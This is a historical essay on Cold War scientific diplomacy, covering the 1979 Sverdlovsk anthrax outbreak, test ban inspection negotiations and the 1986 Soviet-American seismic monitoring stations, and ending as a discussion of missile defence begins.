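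Talensky, Topchiev and Pavlichenko could listen to Western arguments but had no power to put them in front of other Soviet readers, as a dispute over a proposed international journal on arms control showed. All three sat on its editorial board, and Brennan thought they wanted it to succeed. If the editors could not agree on every paper, each side would control its own part of the journal, and all of it would circulate in Russian. In London, the Soviet members said there could be no freely distributed Russian edition for the time being. Talensky was visibly reluctant to deliver this news.

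### An outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Brennan could judge how sincere Artsimovich seemed, but he could not check whether the Soviet Union had mobile missiles. Western scientists had the same difficulty with the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals. The outbreak killed at least 68 people that spring, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock that people can catch by handling or eating infected animals, or by breathing in spores, the hardy dormant form of the bacterium.

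A Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt reported in January 1980 that an explosion at a military installation had released a cloud of the bacteria. If the installation was making biological weapons, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing or producing them but set up no system of inspection. In March 1980 the American embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. The Soviet government replied within days that people had eaten infected meat, which private sellers had sold in breach of veterinary rules.

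American intelligence agencies did not believe this. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard University, to examine its evidence, much of which was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. He was not convinced by the agencies' explanation either. Washington also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson later helped to show that this charge was unfounded. Wampler and Blanton think the experience probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk.

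### What Pugwash did

Meselson wanted to put his questions to Soviet experts and tried to reach them through his cousin Martin Kaplan, the secretary-general of Pugwash. In the interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, published by Statecraft, Meselson recalled that Kaplan introduced him to Kirill Dumayev, a Soviet official visiting Geneva for Pugwash. When Meselson said he wanted to go to Sverdlovsk, Dumayev replied, "Why not?" The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists Meselson's written proposal of July 1983 and a series of letters from Kaplan in support. Meselson was also trying to bring Soviet experts to the United States, but that plan failed after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September.

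Kaplan tried again in February 1986. Fokin (1986), a member of the Academy, replied on 8 May, turning down a visit by American specialists "because of a lack of questions for discussion". Kaplan then turned to more powerful officials. He spoke twice that summer to Nikolai Chervov, the general in charge of arms control on the Soviet General Staff, and on 7 July he approached Viktor Issraelyan, the Soviet disarmament ambassador in Geneva. The Soviet embassy in Washington invited Meselson on 23 August. Kaplan later wrote to Meselson, giving Issraelyan most of the credit for the invitation but adding that Chervov might have played a part.

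Pugwash's secretary-general used his contacts to arrange for Meselson, a private scientist, to meet officials who had refused to talk for six years. The Soviet health ministry held the meetings in Moscow, and the Soviet side paid Meselson's expenses. Pugwash did not convene the meetings, choose the doctors or vouch for what the doctors told him.

### The doctors' account

Meselson met four doctors in Moscow from 27 to 30 August 1986. Pyotr Burgasov, a deputy minister of health, had been in charge of the medical response in 1979. Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist, and his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated the patients. Ivan Bezdenezhnykh had investigated how the disease spread. The doctors said they had orders to give Meselson everything he wanted.

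Meselson (1986), in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, set out the Soviet account. In this account, fodder was short after a wet summer in 1978, and the authorities let private owners buy animal feed made from ground slaughterhouse waste. A plant at Aramil, south-east of the city, failed to sterilise one lot of 29 tons and sold it between 25 and 29 March. Sheep and cows caught anthrax, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat illegally. Ninety-six people fell ill between 4 April and mid-May, and 64 died. All the dead had intestinal anthrax, which comes from eating infected meat.

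The doctors gave Meselson daily totals of new patients, original posters and leaflets warning people not to buy private meat, and a ministry report dated 25 May 1979. Nikiforov showed 14 colour photographs from autopsies. The doctors said laboratory tests had found the same strain of the bacterium in the feed, the meat and the victims. They also admitted embarrassing details, such as that workers at Aramil had moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows. These admissions made the story easier to believe, because people do not usually invent such details about their own public health system.

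Meselson visited the U.S. Embassy while he was still in Moscow. In *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson* (1986), the embassy told Washington that he "had no way of knowing whether the Soviet story was true", though he thought it was coherent. If it was false, the doctors had rehearsed it well. Meselson asked Burgasov how he could get to Sverdlovsk to see the suspected plant. Burgasov said it was outside his jurisdiction but he would find out.

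The laboratory evidence was weaker than it seemed. The Soviet tests had compared the bacteria by the shape of their outer capsule and how deadly they were to mice. Kaplan, who also advised the World Health Organization on science, wrote to Meselson that such tests were "certainly not conclusive" and asked whether anyone had kept the strains. He still thought the account as a whole made "a very good case".

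The geneticist Joshua Lederberg got an answer to the question about the strains that October, when he visited Moscow with a group from the US National Academy of Sciences, on a trip not connected with Pugwash. Nikiforov told him that he did not believe anyone had saved them. Neither Nikiforov nor Yampolskaya had the case records, and Bezdenezhnykh, who knew most about how the disease had spread, had just died. Lederberg still wrote in his memorandum on the visit that he had "very little doubt" that the two doctors were describing their own experience of an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. He thought the American government would be extremely imprudent to go on citing the epidemic as evidence of a treaty violation.

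The two American visits also produced contradictory accounts. In August the doctors said that no two patients came from the same household, which was odd if the cause was meat, because families eat together. In October Nikiforov told Lederberg that he remembered one family with as many as three victims, and perhaps ten families with more than one. Lederberg had heard Meselson speak about his trip but did not yet have his written notes, so he would have had trouble noticing the difference.

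### The tour of April 1988

Meselson went back to Moscow in January 1988, straight after a Pugwash workshop in Geneva, to arrange for the doctors to visit the United States. Pugwash had earlier made introductions, and it now helped with the visit itself. On 15 February Kaplan wrote to General Chervov on behalf of Pugwash, asking him to telephone the health ministry and make sure that the doctors applied for their visas in good time (Pugwash 1988). He said that they would lecture on the outbreak "as a natural occurrence", and that this would "go far in neutralizing" the accusations of what he called anti-Soviet individuals. Kaplan had pointed out the weakness of the tests in 1986. He was now helping to promote the story, although he was no better able to check it.

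Between 10 and 17 April, Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third doctor spoke to a total of more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the parent body of the American Pugwash group, was the main host, and the MacArthur Foundation paid. On 22 April, Kaplan thanked Chervov for his help and enclosed a newspaper report (Kaplan 1988).

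Meselson gradually became less cautious in public. In January 1988 he told American diplomats that the Soviet explanation was completely plausible, but that whether it was completely truthful "was another question", according to *Discussions on 1979 Sverdlovsk "Anthrax" Incident and Current Status of Chemical Weapons* (U.S. Embassy in Moscow, 1988). That September, in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988), he called it plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, and proposed that American and Soviet scientists study the records and interview survivors together. In 1989 he testified to the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. By then he had heard the account in much more detail, but always from the same small group of officials, and he had still not been to Sverdlovsk.

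### The map of victims

The Soviet press began to question the official story in 1990. In February 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin told President George Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological weapons installation. Yeltsin had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and he later said the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible. His statement was important but not conclusive, since he was repeating what others had told him and had political reasons to expose his predecessors.

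Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992, and the work continued in August 1993. Local pathologists had kept material from the autopsies, and slides of tissue from between the victims' lungs showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Team members also went door to door to ask families about the dead. They had wondered whether people would throw them out, but The Scientist's *Matthew Meselson* quotes him as saying "everybody gave them tea and cake".

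The team used the interviews to map where the victims had lived and worked. Meselson, Guillemin, Hugh-Jones and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military plant, known as Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further south along the same line, which was parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the first people fell ill.

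Contaminated meat could not plausibly have produced this pattern. Shoppers would have carried it home from the markets in many directions, and the cases would have clustered in families. A cloud of spores drifting from one point would infect whoever was under it, whether at home, at work or in a field. The map also showed why about 30 per cent of the patients worked at one ceramics factory, which lay under the path of the cloud. The doctors had told Meselson about these workers in 1986 and had attributed their illness to a delivery of beef to the factory on 8 April, but the first patients had reached hospital four days before that.

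Both sides had wondered why people kept falling ill for six weeks. Kaplan had thought this was the one slightly awkward feature of the Soviet account. American analysts had thought that some people inhaled spores and others later ate infected meat. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s indicated that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to produce symptoms, so a single release could explain all the cases. Meselson told reporters that the findings were "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

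The map proved where the spores came from but not what the plant was doing with them. Meselson estimated that a gram or less had escaped, which could have come from defensive research that the convention allowed. American specialists thought it was more like pounds. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

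Some Russian officers continued to deny everything. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev argued that there could not have been a single military release, because experts had found four strains. In 1986 the doctors had used the opposite claim, that all the samples were one strain, to connect the victims with the feed from Aramil.

### Whether the doctors knew

Much of what the doctors told Meselson was accurate. They reported 64 deaths, close to the later count, and the hospital and treatment they described were real. The cause they gave was false, and the evidence about whether officials knew this varies from one to another.

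The newspaper Dawn reports that the military told the civilian authorities nothing about the accident, so doctors arriving from Moscow may at first have known no more than their local colleagues. But some of those colleagues soon stopped believing that meat was the cause. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, said decades later that he had known immediately that the disease could not have come from food, because of when and where people fell ill. "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," he recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. His account may owe something to hindsight, since he spent months seizing and testing meat as if he believed the official story. But he also described KGB officers taking medical records from his office, which they would have been unlikely to do over an ordinary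 food scare.

Burgasov was in overall charge of the response and could have seen all the figures. He is the most likely of the four to have known, although no document published so far proves it.

Nikiforov's case depends on the condition of the victims' lungs. He told Lederberg that he had seen inhaled anthrax some years earlier in Albania, and that its distinctive sign, damage to the lung tissue, was missing in Sverdlovsk. The doctors had told Meselson that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in every case. But in an extract from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* on AbeBooks, the pathologist Lev Grinberg remembers three women with "sharp hemorrhagic changes in their lungs" and lymph nodes. Nikiforov knew what to look for and had access to the autopsies, so it is hard to see how he could have been sure the lungs were clear.

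Yampolskaya was probably sincere. She told Lederberg that she had known no details of how the disease spread until she heard Bezdenezhnykh explain it to Meselson, and that only then did she realise the epidemic had political overtones. She later worked with Meselson and co-wrote the 1994 paper that disproved the story.

### Facts that only one side can inspect

Lederberg was a good judge of scientists, and he was right that Nikiforov and Yampolskaya were describing patients they had treated. But their sincerity about the patients was not evidence about the plant. A state that wants foreigners to believe something false can send honest specialists who know only part of the story, and they will be more convincing than liars because they have nothing to hide.

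Lederberg partly saw this. He wrote that none of the medical questions addressed the military plant's purpose, and he suggested asking the Soviet side whether it would accept any form of inspection there, as a test of its new openness. In January 1988, Meselson asked a Soviet colonel about a possible visit. The colonel said Moscow would have to consider it on the basis of reciprocity, which presumably meant the Americans would have to open one of their laboratories. In the issue of its newsletter that carried Meselson's article, the Federation of American Scientists urged both governments to open laboratories.

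The test ban was an easier subject for scientists because shock waves from an underground explosion cross borders, so both sides could study the same recordings. No instrument outside the Soviet Union could have shown what had happened in Sverdlovsk. Pugwash's specialists understood this problem well, having worked on trial inspections of biological laboratories in the 1960s. Perry Robinson writes that openness was one of the ideas they pressed most consistently. Kaplan was central to that work, yet he helped to spread an explanation that nobody had been able to check.

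Scientists who doubted the Soviet story had to rely on the American government instead. Meselson complained in 1988 that the American evidence and the official assessment of it were still largely classified. He could not fully discuss the basis for the American accusation, whereas the Soviet explanation came with photographs, statistics and four doctors who answered questions for three days. The American agencies were right about the main point, but an outside scientist had little way of knowing that until he could go to Sverdlovsk and talk to people neither government had chosen.

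## What each side could commit to: nuclear test inspection, 1958 to 1986

The Soviet colonel told Meselson in January 1988 that Moscow would have to consider a visit to the Sverdlovsk plant. He may have been honest, but he had no authority to allow the visit himself. Delegates and professors at Pugwash could likewise be sincere about what they hoped to do but unable to do it.

A commitment is a promise that someone has the power to keep. The most ambitious commitments bind a government, for example to stop testing nuclear weapons. Others grant access to a site, such as a test range or a laboratory. A representative of an academy or a private society can promise that it will host a meeting, send people or find money. A promise to report a proposal to leaders is more modest, but it was often what the other side wanted most. Individuals can also promise to attend, sign a statement or keep a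 conversation private, as long as nobody else can forbid it.

| Kind of commitment | Soviet delegate | Independent Western scientist | Western government adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind a government | No, but he could announce what his leaders had already decided | No | No, but he could predict what his government would do |
| Grant access to a site | Only with the leadership's approval | Only to a place that he or his employer controlled | Only if the responsible agency agreed |
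| Speak for an institution | Often, for the Academy, within limits the party had cleared | Sometimes, for a private group that had authorised him | Only on instructions, though foreigners might take any remark as official |
| Report a proposal to leaders | Yes, usually in writing and with his own comments | He could write to officials, who might not answer | Yes, in some cases to the president |
| Answer for his own conduct | Partly, since he needed approval to travel or publish | Mostly | Mostly, within the limits of secrecy and his official duties |

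Soviet delegates could often commit an institution more easily than Americans could. One evening during the Cambridge conference in August 1962, Brennan and four other Americans met Topchiev, Talensky, Emelyanov and two of their colleagues to discuss a full-time study group of Soviet and American scholars. The Soviets had said the previous November that they were committed to the plan. Brennan recorded that they now said they were still ready and were waiting for the Americans, who had not finished finding participants. The Academy could assign people to the group once the party agreed, whereas the American committee had to persuade each scholar separately. The party evidently objected much less to a few scholars talking in private than to a Russian edition of the arms control journal, which its delegates had to refuse a few days later.

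### The experts' report of 1958

Even government-appointed scientists could not necessarily commit their governments. In April 1958 President Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev suggesting that technical experts from both sides study how to detect violations of a test ban. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the test ban negotiations, write that the State Department drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Khrushchev's acceptance surprised most American policymakers, and nobody had worked out what Washington would do if the experts agreed. Before the experts met in Geneva on 1 July, Moscow insisted that agreement among them would commit governments to stop testing, which Washington denied.

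The experts agreed to recommend a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts, each with a staff of about 30. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the Western delegations kept the decision on whether to stop testing off the agenda, but several of the technical agreements reflected Soviet political concessions. The Soviet experts had apparently arrived with permission to concede policy points by agreeing to findings about instruments.

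As a result, the Soviets treated the report as a bargain, while the Americans treated it as a finding that better evidence could overturn. From January 1959 the Americans wanted to revise it because new seismic data suggested that underground explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, replied that the governments had already accepted the report, and that either side could produce "endless so-called new scientific data". When official experts met again that year, they interpreted the data along national lines, according to a Physics Today article on these early talks.

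The same disagreement affected the number of on-site inspections, in which a team would visit the source of a suspicious tremor. In April 1959 Khrushchev took up British prime minister Harold Macmillan's suggestion of a fixed annual quota. He thought a small number would be enough, because the possibility of a visit would deter cheating. The Americans wanted the quota to depend on how many tremors the instruments would leave unexplained. Tsarapkin ruled this out, saying there could be no agreement if the West wanted to inspect a percentage of thousands of tremors a year. The Soviet Union later offered two or three inspections a year. In November 1961 it withdrew that offer and proposed that each country rely on its own instruments.

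### Six signatures in London

When about 200 scientists gathered in London in September 1962, official negotiations were stuck on whether foreigners could inspect Soviet territory at all. Some participants looked for ways to check on the Soviet Union without revealing where its missiles were. *Faculty Group Speaks On Consequences Of Pugwash Conference* (Bevard, 1962) reported on a panel that several Americans held at Harvard afterwards. Meselson, then a young biology professor, said the Russians thought secrecy made up for having fewer missiles than the Americans. Feld described a scheme in which inspectors could send home only one word, "yes" or "no", and would have to stay in the country until disarmament was complete.

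A proposal for sealed automatic stations had much more effect. An underground explosion sends waves through the ground, as an earthquake does, and a seismometer closer to the source can pick up weaker ones. The earlier plans had put foreign staff at control posts inside the Soviet Union so that nobody could tamper with the readings. An automatic station would need no resident staff and would record tremors inside a sealed container, soon known as a "black box". The host country would hand the containers over from time to time. An international authority would check them for tampering and analyse the records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962).

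Three Americans and three Soviets signed a public statement supporting the idea. The Americans were David Inglis, who had worked on a test ban proposal for the Federation in 1954; Alexander Rich, a biophysicist at MIT; and Richard Leghorn, a member of the American committee for the joint study group. None of them was a seismologist or spoke for the government. The Soviets were Artsimovich, Tamm and the seismologist Yuri Riznichenko. Two of them had already represented their state on this subject, Tamm on the Soviet panel of experts at Geneva in 1958 and Riznichenko in later official talks.

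The six wrote that such a system would give an international commission enough data that it would "need to request very few on-site inspections". Jacobson and Stein point out that this implied there would have to be some. The Soviet government at the time rejected any obligation to accept inspectors, so the three Soviet signers had signed a statement that differed slightly from its policy. They probably had permission, since a delegate who needed approval to publish an article at home would have been rash to sign it on his own authority.

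The idea reached both governments quickly. On 29 September 1962, three weeks after the London conference, Kennedy and his advisers discussed a message from Khrushchev about a temporary halt to tests. In the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Llewellyn Thompson wonders whether the offer might include "those automatic stations". By early November there were hints in New York, Moscow and Geneva that the Soviet Union might adopt the scientists' suggestion.

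It did so on 3 December, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, but left out part of what the six had said. In the Soviet version the stations would make both foreign supervision and on-site inspections unnecessary. A week later the Soviet delegation named three sites, near Kokchetav, Bodaibo and Yakutsk. It also said foreigners from an international centre could help deliver and replace the boxes, provided they travelled in Soviet aircraft with Soviet personnel. Jacobson and Stein consider this a significant step, because for a year Moscow had been unwilling to let any foreigners in to monitor a test ban.

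Western governments liked the stations but thought three were too few and most were badly placed. The British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament on 19 December that they could help to detect tremors, and to some extent identify them, but could not remove the need for some inspections, according to Hansard (1962). Kennedy explained in a letter to Khrushchev dated 28 December that the three sites lay outside the regions where most Soviet earthquakes occurred. Stations there would pick up more tremors, he wrote, but they had to be close to the earthquakes to show that a suspicious tremor was only an earthquake. He asked for several around Kamchatka and Tashkent. He also wanted visiting observers to bring portable seismometers to set up beside the permanent instruments, which would have let them compare readings.

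Neither leader claimed the idea for his own side. Khrushchev had written on 19 December that British scientists had proposed the boxes at Pugwash. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He added that the American signers had been "speaking as individuals" and had not discussed the matter with responsible officials. Both versions were convenient, because Khrushchev would be making a concession by accepting a Western proposal, while Kennedy would owe nothing in return for a Soviet one. The origin is less clear than either man suggested, since American negotiators had earlier proposed unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed ones.

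Khrushchev agreed on 7 January 1963 to move two of the stations. Official talks began in Washington a week later. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that the Soviet representative, Nikolai Fedorenko, handed over a list of 73 ordinary Soviet seismic stations and agreed that they could send data to an international centre. By the end of the month the two governments had agreed on three sites for automatic stations in each country, and the Soviets had supplied measurements of the background noise at their own sites. The Americans had started with ten areas in the Soviet Union and eventually said that seven stations might be enough, but the Soviets would not go above three.

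Six scientists who had no power to bind anyone produced a proposal that two governments were negotiating in detail less than five months later. Khrushchev's letter mentioned the Pugwash meeting, so there is evidence of the connection beyond participants' memories. The Cuban missile crisis in October also strongly influenced the timing. Jacobson and Stein think it was at least a major reason for the new Soviet flexibility. The two sides could not agree on inspections, so the stations never became part of a treaty.

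### Two or three inspections, or eight to ten

Before the autumn of 1962, the Americans had been asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered Kennedy two or three in a letter of 19 December. He wrote that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned no figure except eight to ten.

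Dean and Kuznetsov had met in New York on 30 October and 7 November. In Jacobson and Stein's narrative, Dean spoke only of "a small number" at the first meeting and disclosed the figure of eight to ten at the second. Dean maintained that he had told Kuznetsov both times that two or three would not be enough. If he gave no figure on 30 October, the meeting Khrushchev cited, the Soviets had only a vague phrase for a week. But they had heard the higher figure six weeks before Khrushchev wrote.

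The figure of two or three was the old Soviet offer, and Kuznetsov seems to have brought it with him, so it probably did not come from Dean. Jacobson and Stein write that on 30 October Kuznetsov read Dean a draft of a letter Khrushchev was going to send. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, which is apparently Dean's own account, describes Kuznetsov reading aloud a memorandum in which Khrushchev set a maximum of two or three automatic stations and two or three inspections by invitation. If this was the same occasion, the Soviet figure had been written down before Dean had a chance to say what Washington would accept.

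The other conversation was a private meeting in Washington in late October 1962 between Jerome Wiesner, by then Kennedy's science adviser, and Evgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist he knew from Pugwash. According to Jacobson and Stein, whose version evidently comes from the American side, Wiesner wanted to get the talks moving again. He said he was confident that the United States could reduce the number of inspections it asked for if the Soviet Union returned to its earlier position and accepted a small number. He hoped the two sides could agree on a figure once they had settled the principle.

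Soviet delegates described the conversation differently at Geneva early in 1963. They said there had been two informal meetings, one in Washington and one in New York, and that Wiesner had told Fedorov that a quota of two or three would open the way to an agreement.

The two accounts are closer than they look. The Soviet Union's earlier position had been two or three inspections. If Wiesner asked it to return to that position and promised American movement in exchange, Fedorov could easily have thought that two or three would be enough. A report to Moscow could easily have left out Wiesner's other point, that the two sides would then have to bargain over the number. Some American officials conceded that the Soviets might have "honestly misunderstood".

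Western delegates flatly rejected the Soviet version of what Dean had said, but about Wiesner they said only that no "official representative" of the United States had ever accepted two or three inspections. This answer was weak because Wiesner worked in the White House and had spent part of 1962 explaining the American technical case to the neutral countries at the conference. Those countries' diplomats could hardly regard him as a private citizen, and Jacobson and Stein think the failure to deny the story hurt the American position with these diplomats.

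Wiesner held an official post, and the Soviet side had long wanted Pugwash to give it access to such people, so Moscow did not simply mistake a private person's opinion for official policy. If his account is right, Moscow treated his forecast of how Washington would bargain as an actual American offer. He was not forecasting two or three inspections, either. Within the administration, he argued that five a year would give adequate security, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was reportedly willing to settle for six. Even if Fedorov had reported Wiesner's private opinion exactly, Khrushchev would still have offered too little.

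It is less certain that the Soviet leadership was really misled. The main evidence is Khrushchev's own account to the American editor Norman Cousins in 1963. He said he had taken reports of Dean's and Wiesner's remarks to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, and persuaded it to restore the offer of three inspections. When the Americans asked for more, he said, he felt betrayed and could not ask his colleagues for another concession after assuring them that the first would be enough. He had good reason to tell it this way, because it made the Americans responsible for the deadlock. His December letter cited Dean but not Wiesner, whose conversation with Fedorov became part of the Soviet case only later. But Khrushchev may have left Wiesner out because the meeting was private, and he did make a real concession that December, which did him some political harm.

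Kennedy also misread the offer. He told Khrushchev he had hoped the Soviet Union would respond to the American reduction with an equivalent move. He saw two or three inspections as a starting point from which Moscow would come up while Washington came down. Khrushchev presented the same figure as the concession he would make to get an agreement, and in January he called it "a serious step in your direction".

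Nobody on the American side could have promised to accept a quota of three inspections a year. William Foster, who ran the government's disarmament agency, argued that an inspecting country would have to save one or two inspections for the end of the year, because otherwise a country that wanted to cheat could wait until they were used up. A quota of three could then leave only one for most of the year. In February 1963 he told Kuznetsov that the United States could accept seven, as part of wider verification arrangements.

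The Americans had not yet settled their position on those arrangements. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner told the disarmament agency's deputy director that the number of inspections was the main issue, but that the government lacked a clear position on many of the others. By April it had spelled out its terms. For example, a team could search up to 500 square kilometres, and the other side would choose the team's leader and most of its technical staff. Soviet delegates refused to discuss any of these terms until the West accepted their number of inspections.

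The Senate was a further obstacle. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who supported a ban, told other delegations at Geneva that the Senate would not ratify a treaty with only three inspections. In May the staff of Senator Joseph Clark counted at most 57 senators in favour of the administration's own, stricter proposal, ten short of the two-thirds it needed. Wiesner could not commit Kennedy, who in turn could not commit the Senate. Khrushchev claimed that he had also had to win over his colleagues, but they met in private, so an American scientist at Pugwash could not know how many of them would support him.

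The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out, and it set up no system of inspection.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

More than twenty years later, American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. Soviet and American scientists arranged this directly, outside Pugwash. Gorbachev had announced a halt to Soviet underground tests from 6 August 1985 and later extended it through 1986. President Reagan's administration wanted to develop new weapons and did not join. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), a memoir by the American physicist Frank von Hippel, officials said the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and did not need another soon. They also suggested that Moscow might be cheating with small explosions in Kazakhstan.

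Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Academy, wanted to show that outsiders could check for nuclear tests. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, he proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and suggested raising the money from private donors. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." All three authors took part in these events and are proud of them, so their account of the practical steps is more reliable than their estimate of the effects.

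Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, made a more definite proposal at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. The NRDC and the Academy would jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. Velikhov needed the government's permission. He consulted his colleagues, sought approval over a weekend, and then signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind.

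Velikhov got his answer within a weekend, which was unusually fast. Szilard's small meeting had waited more than two years after the party approved it, and Velikhov was asking for much more, since he wanted to let foreigners bring instruments to the edge of a nuclear test range. But he had become a close adviser to Gorbachev, whom he had accompanied to Britain in December 1984, and his request would make Gorbachev's existing policy more convincing. The leadership had already decided to stop testing, so no scientist had to persuade it to do that first.

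American and Soviet seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations around the test site. They tried out seismometers on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres away, and later put permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise.

The team chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake specialists normally studied. Recordings from a Norwegian seismic array on 14 September 1979 illustrate the advantage. They show the long rumble of a distant earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles a second, but between 3.2 and 5.2 cycles a second, a sharp spike from a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan appears about 100 seconds into the recording. Such instruments would therefore have made it harder for a country to hide a small test behind an earthquake. The scientists also set off chemical explosions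 near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried the waves.

Either government could still have stopped the project. Gorbachev's government could have refused that weekend, and it could have closed the stations on its territory at any time. The NRDC needed the American government's permission to ship the seismometers to the Soviet Union and to put stations on federal land around the Nevada site. Von Hippel and colleagues credit DeWind's connections in the Reagan administration with speeding this up. The administration opposed a test ban but chose not to block a private group's attempt to show that one could work. The NRDC also had to recruit its own experts, and Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California put together the American team.

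The Americans were working in Kazakhstan within about two months of the workshop, but the NRDC could not bring the Soviet seismologists to Nevada until two years later, because it did not control the American half of the reciprocal agreement it had signed.

Velikhov later arranged access to places that no academy could have opened on its own. In 1987 he took members of Congress to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, unsuited to directing a defence against missiles, but the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. In July 1989, with Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov obtained the use of a Black Sea Fleet missile cruiser for a day so that scientists could test whether radiation detectors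 would find the nuclear warhead on board. A Soviet detector carried by helicopter picked up the warhead from as far as 70 metres away.

The 1963 proposal for sealed stations failed, although both governments had agreed on sites, while work on the Kazakhstan stations began within weeks of the 1986 agreement. The sealed stations were part of a proposed treaty that also needed an agreed number of inspections and 67 votes in the Senate. The 1986 agreement did not oblige either government to do anything about its weapons, and its signers promised only what they, or someone they could reach, had the power to deliver. Gorbachev could grant access, the NRDC could find the money and the seismologists, and a few officials could decide on the American permits.

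Neither Velikhov nor the NRDC could make the United States stop testing. Von Hippel and his co-authors say that the stations had a dramatic effect in the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 for a moratorium on American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. A moratorium did not have enough support in the Senate for another six years. In October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, President Bush signed a law that halted American tests and required negotiations on a complete ban. The United States signed the resulting treaty in 1996, but the Senate has never approved it.

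## Whose minds changed: missile defence, 1964 to 1972

The best-documented claim that Soviet delegates changed what their government wanted concerns the treaty of May 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The physicist von Hippel (1989) makes the strong form of this claim in *Arms Control Physics*. He writes that American scientists made the case against ABMs in 1964, and that Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov then "helped bring their government around to this position". He cites a footnote in a 1984 book chapter by Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who had worked on the negotiations.

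### The case against defence

An example with invented numbers illustrates the American argument. Suppose country B has 200 warheads that can reach country A, and believes it needs all 200 to deter an attack. A builds 100 interceptors. B's planners have to assume every interceptor will work, so they add 100 warheads. If an interceptor with its share of the radars costs three times as much as a warhead, A has spent three times as much as B, and 200 warheads would still get through. If only half of the interceptors work, 250 would get through, leaving A worse off than if it had built nothing.

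Missile defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. If country A struck first and destroyed 200 of country B's 300 warheads on the ground, B would have 100 left, and A's interceptors might in theory stop them all. This would give A a reason to strike first, and B, knowing this, a reason to strike before A did.

An attacker had other cheap replies to missile defence besides adding warheads. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes a March 1968 *Scientific American* article in which the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained how an attacker could confuse a defender's radar with decoys and jammers, or black it out with a nuclear explosion. American war planners did not trust these methods enough to rely on them, and kept 100 Minuteman missiles assigned to attack the Soviet ABM system.

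This argument was unfamiliar in Moscow. The Soviet Union had shot down one of its own missiles in a test in March 1961 and was building a defence around the capital. Its military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, which gave it little reason to worry that defences reward whoever strikes first. Many Soviet scientists also remembered the German invasion and thought it strange to call the protection of cities a threat.

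### A smaller group than Pugwash

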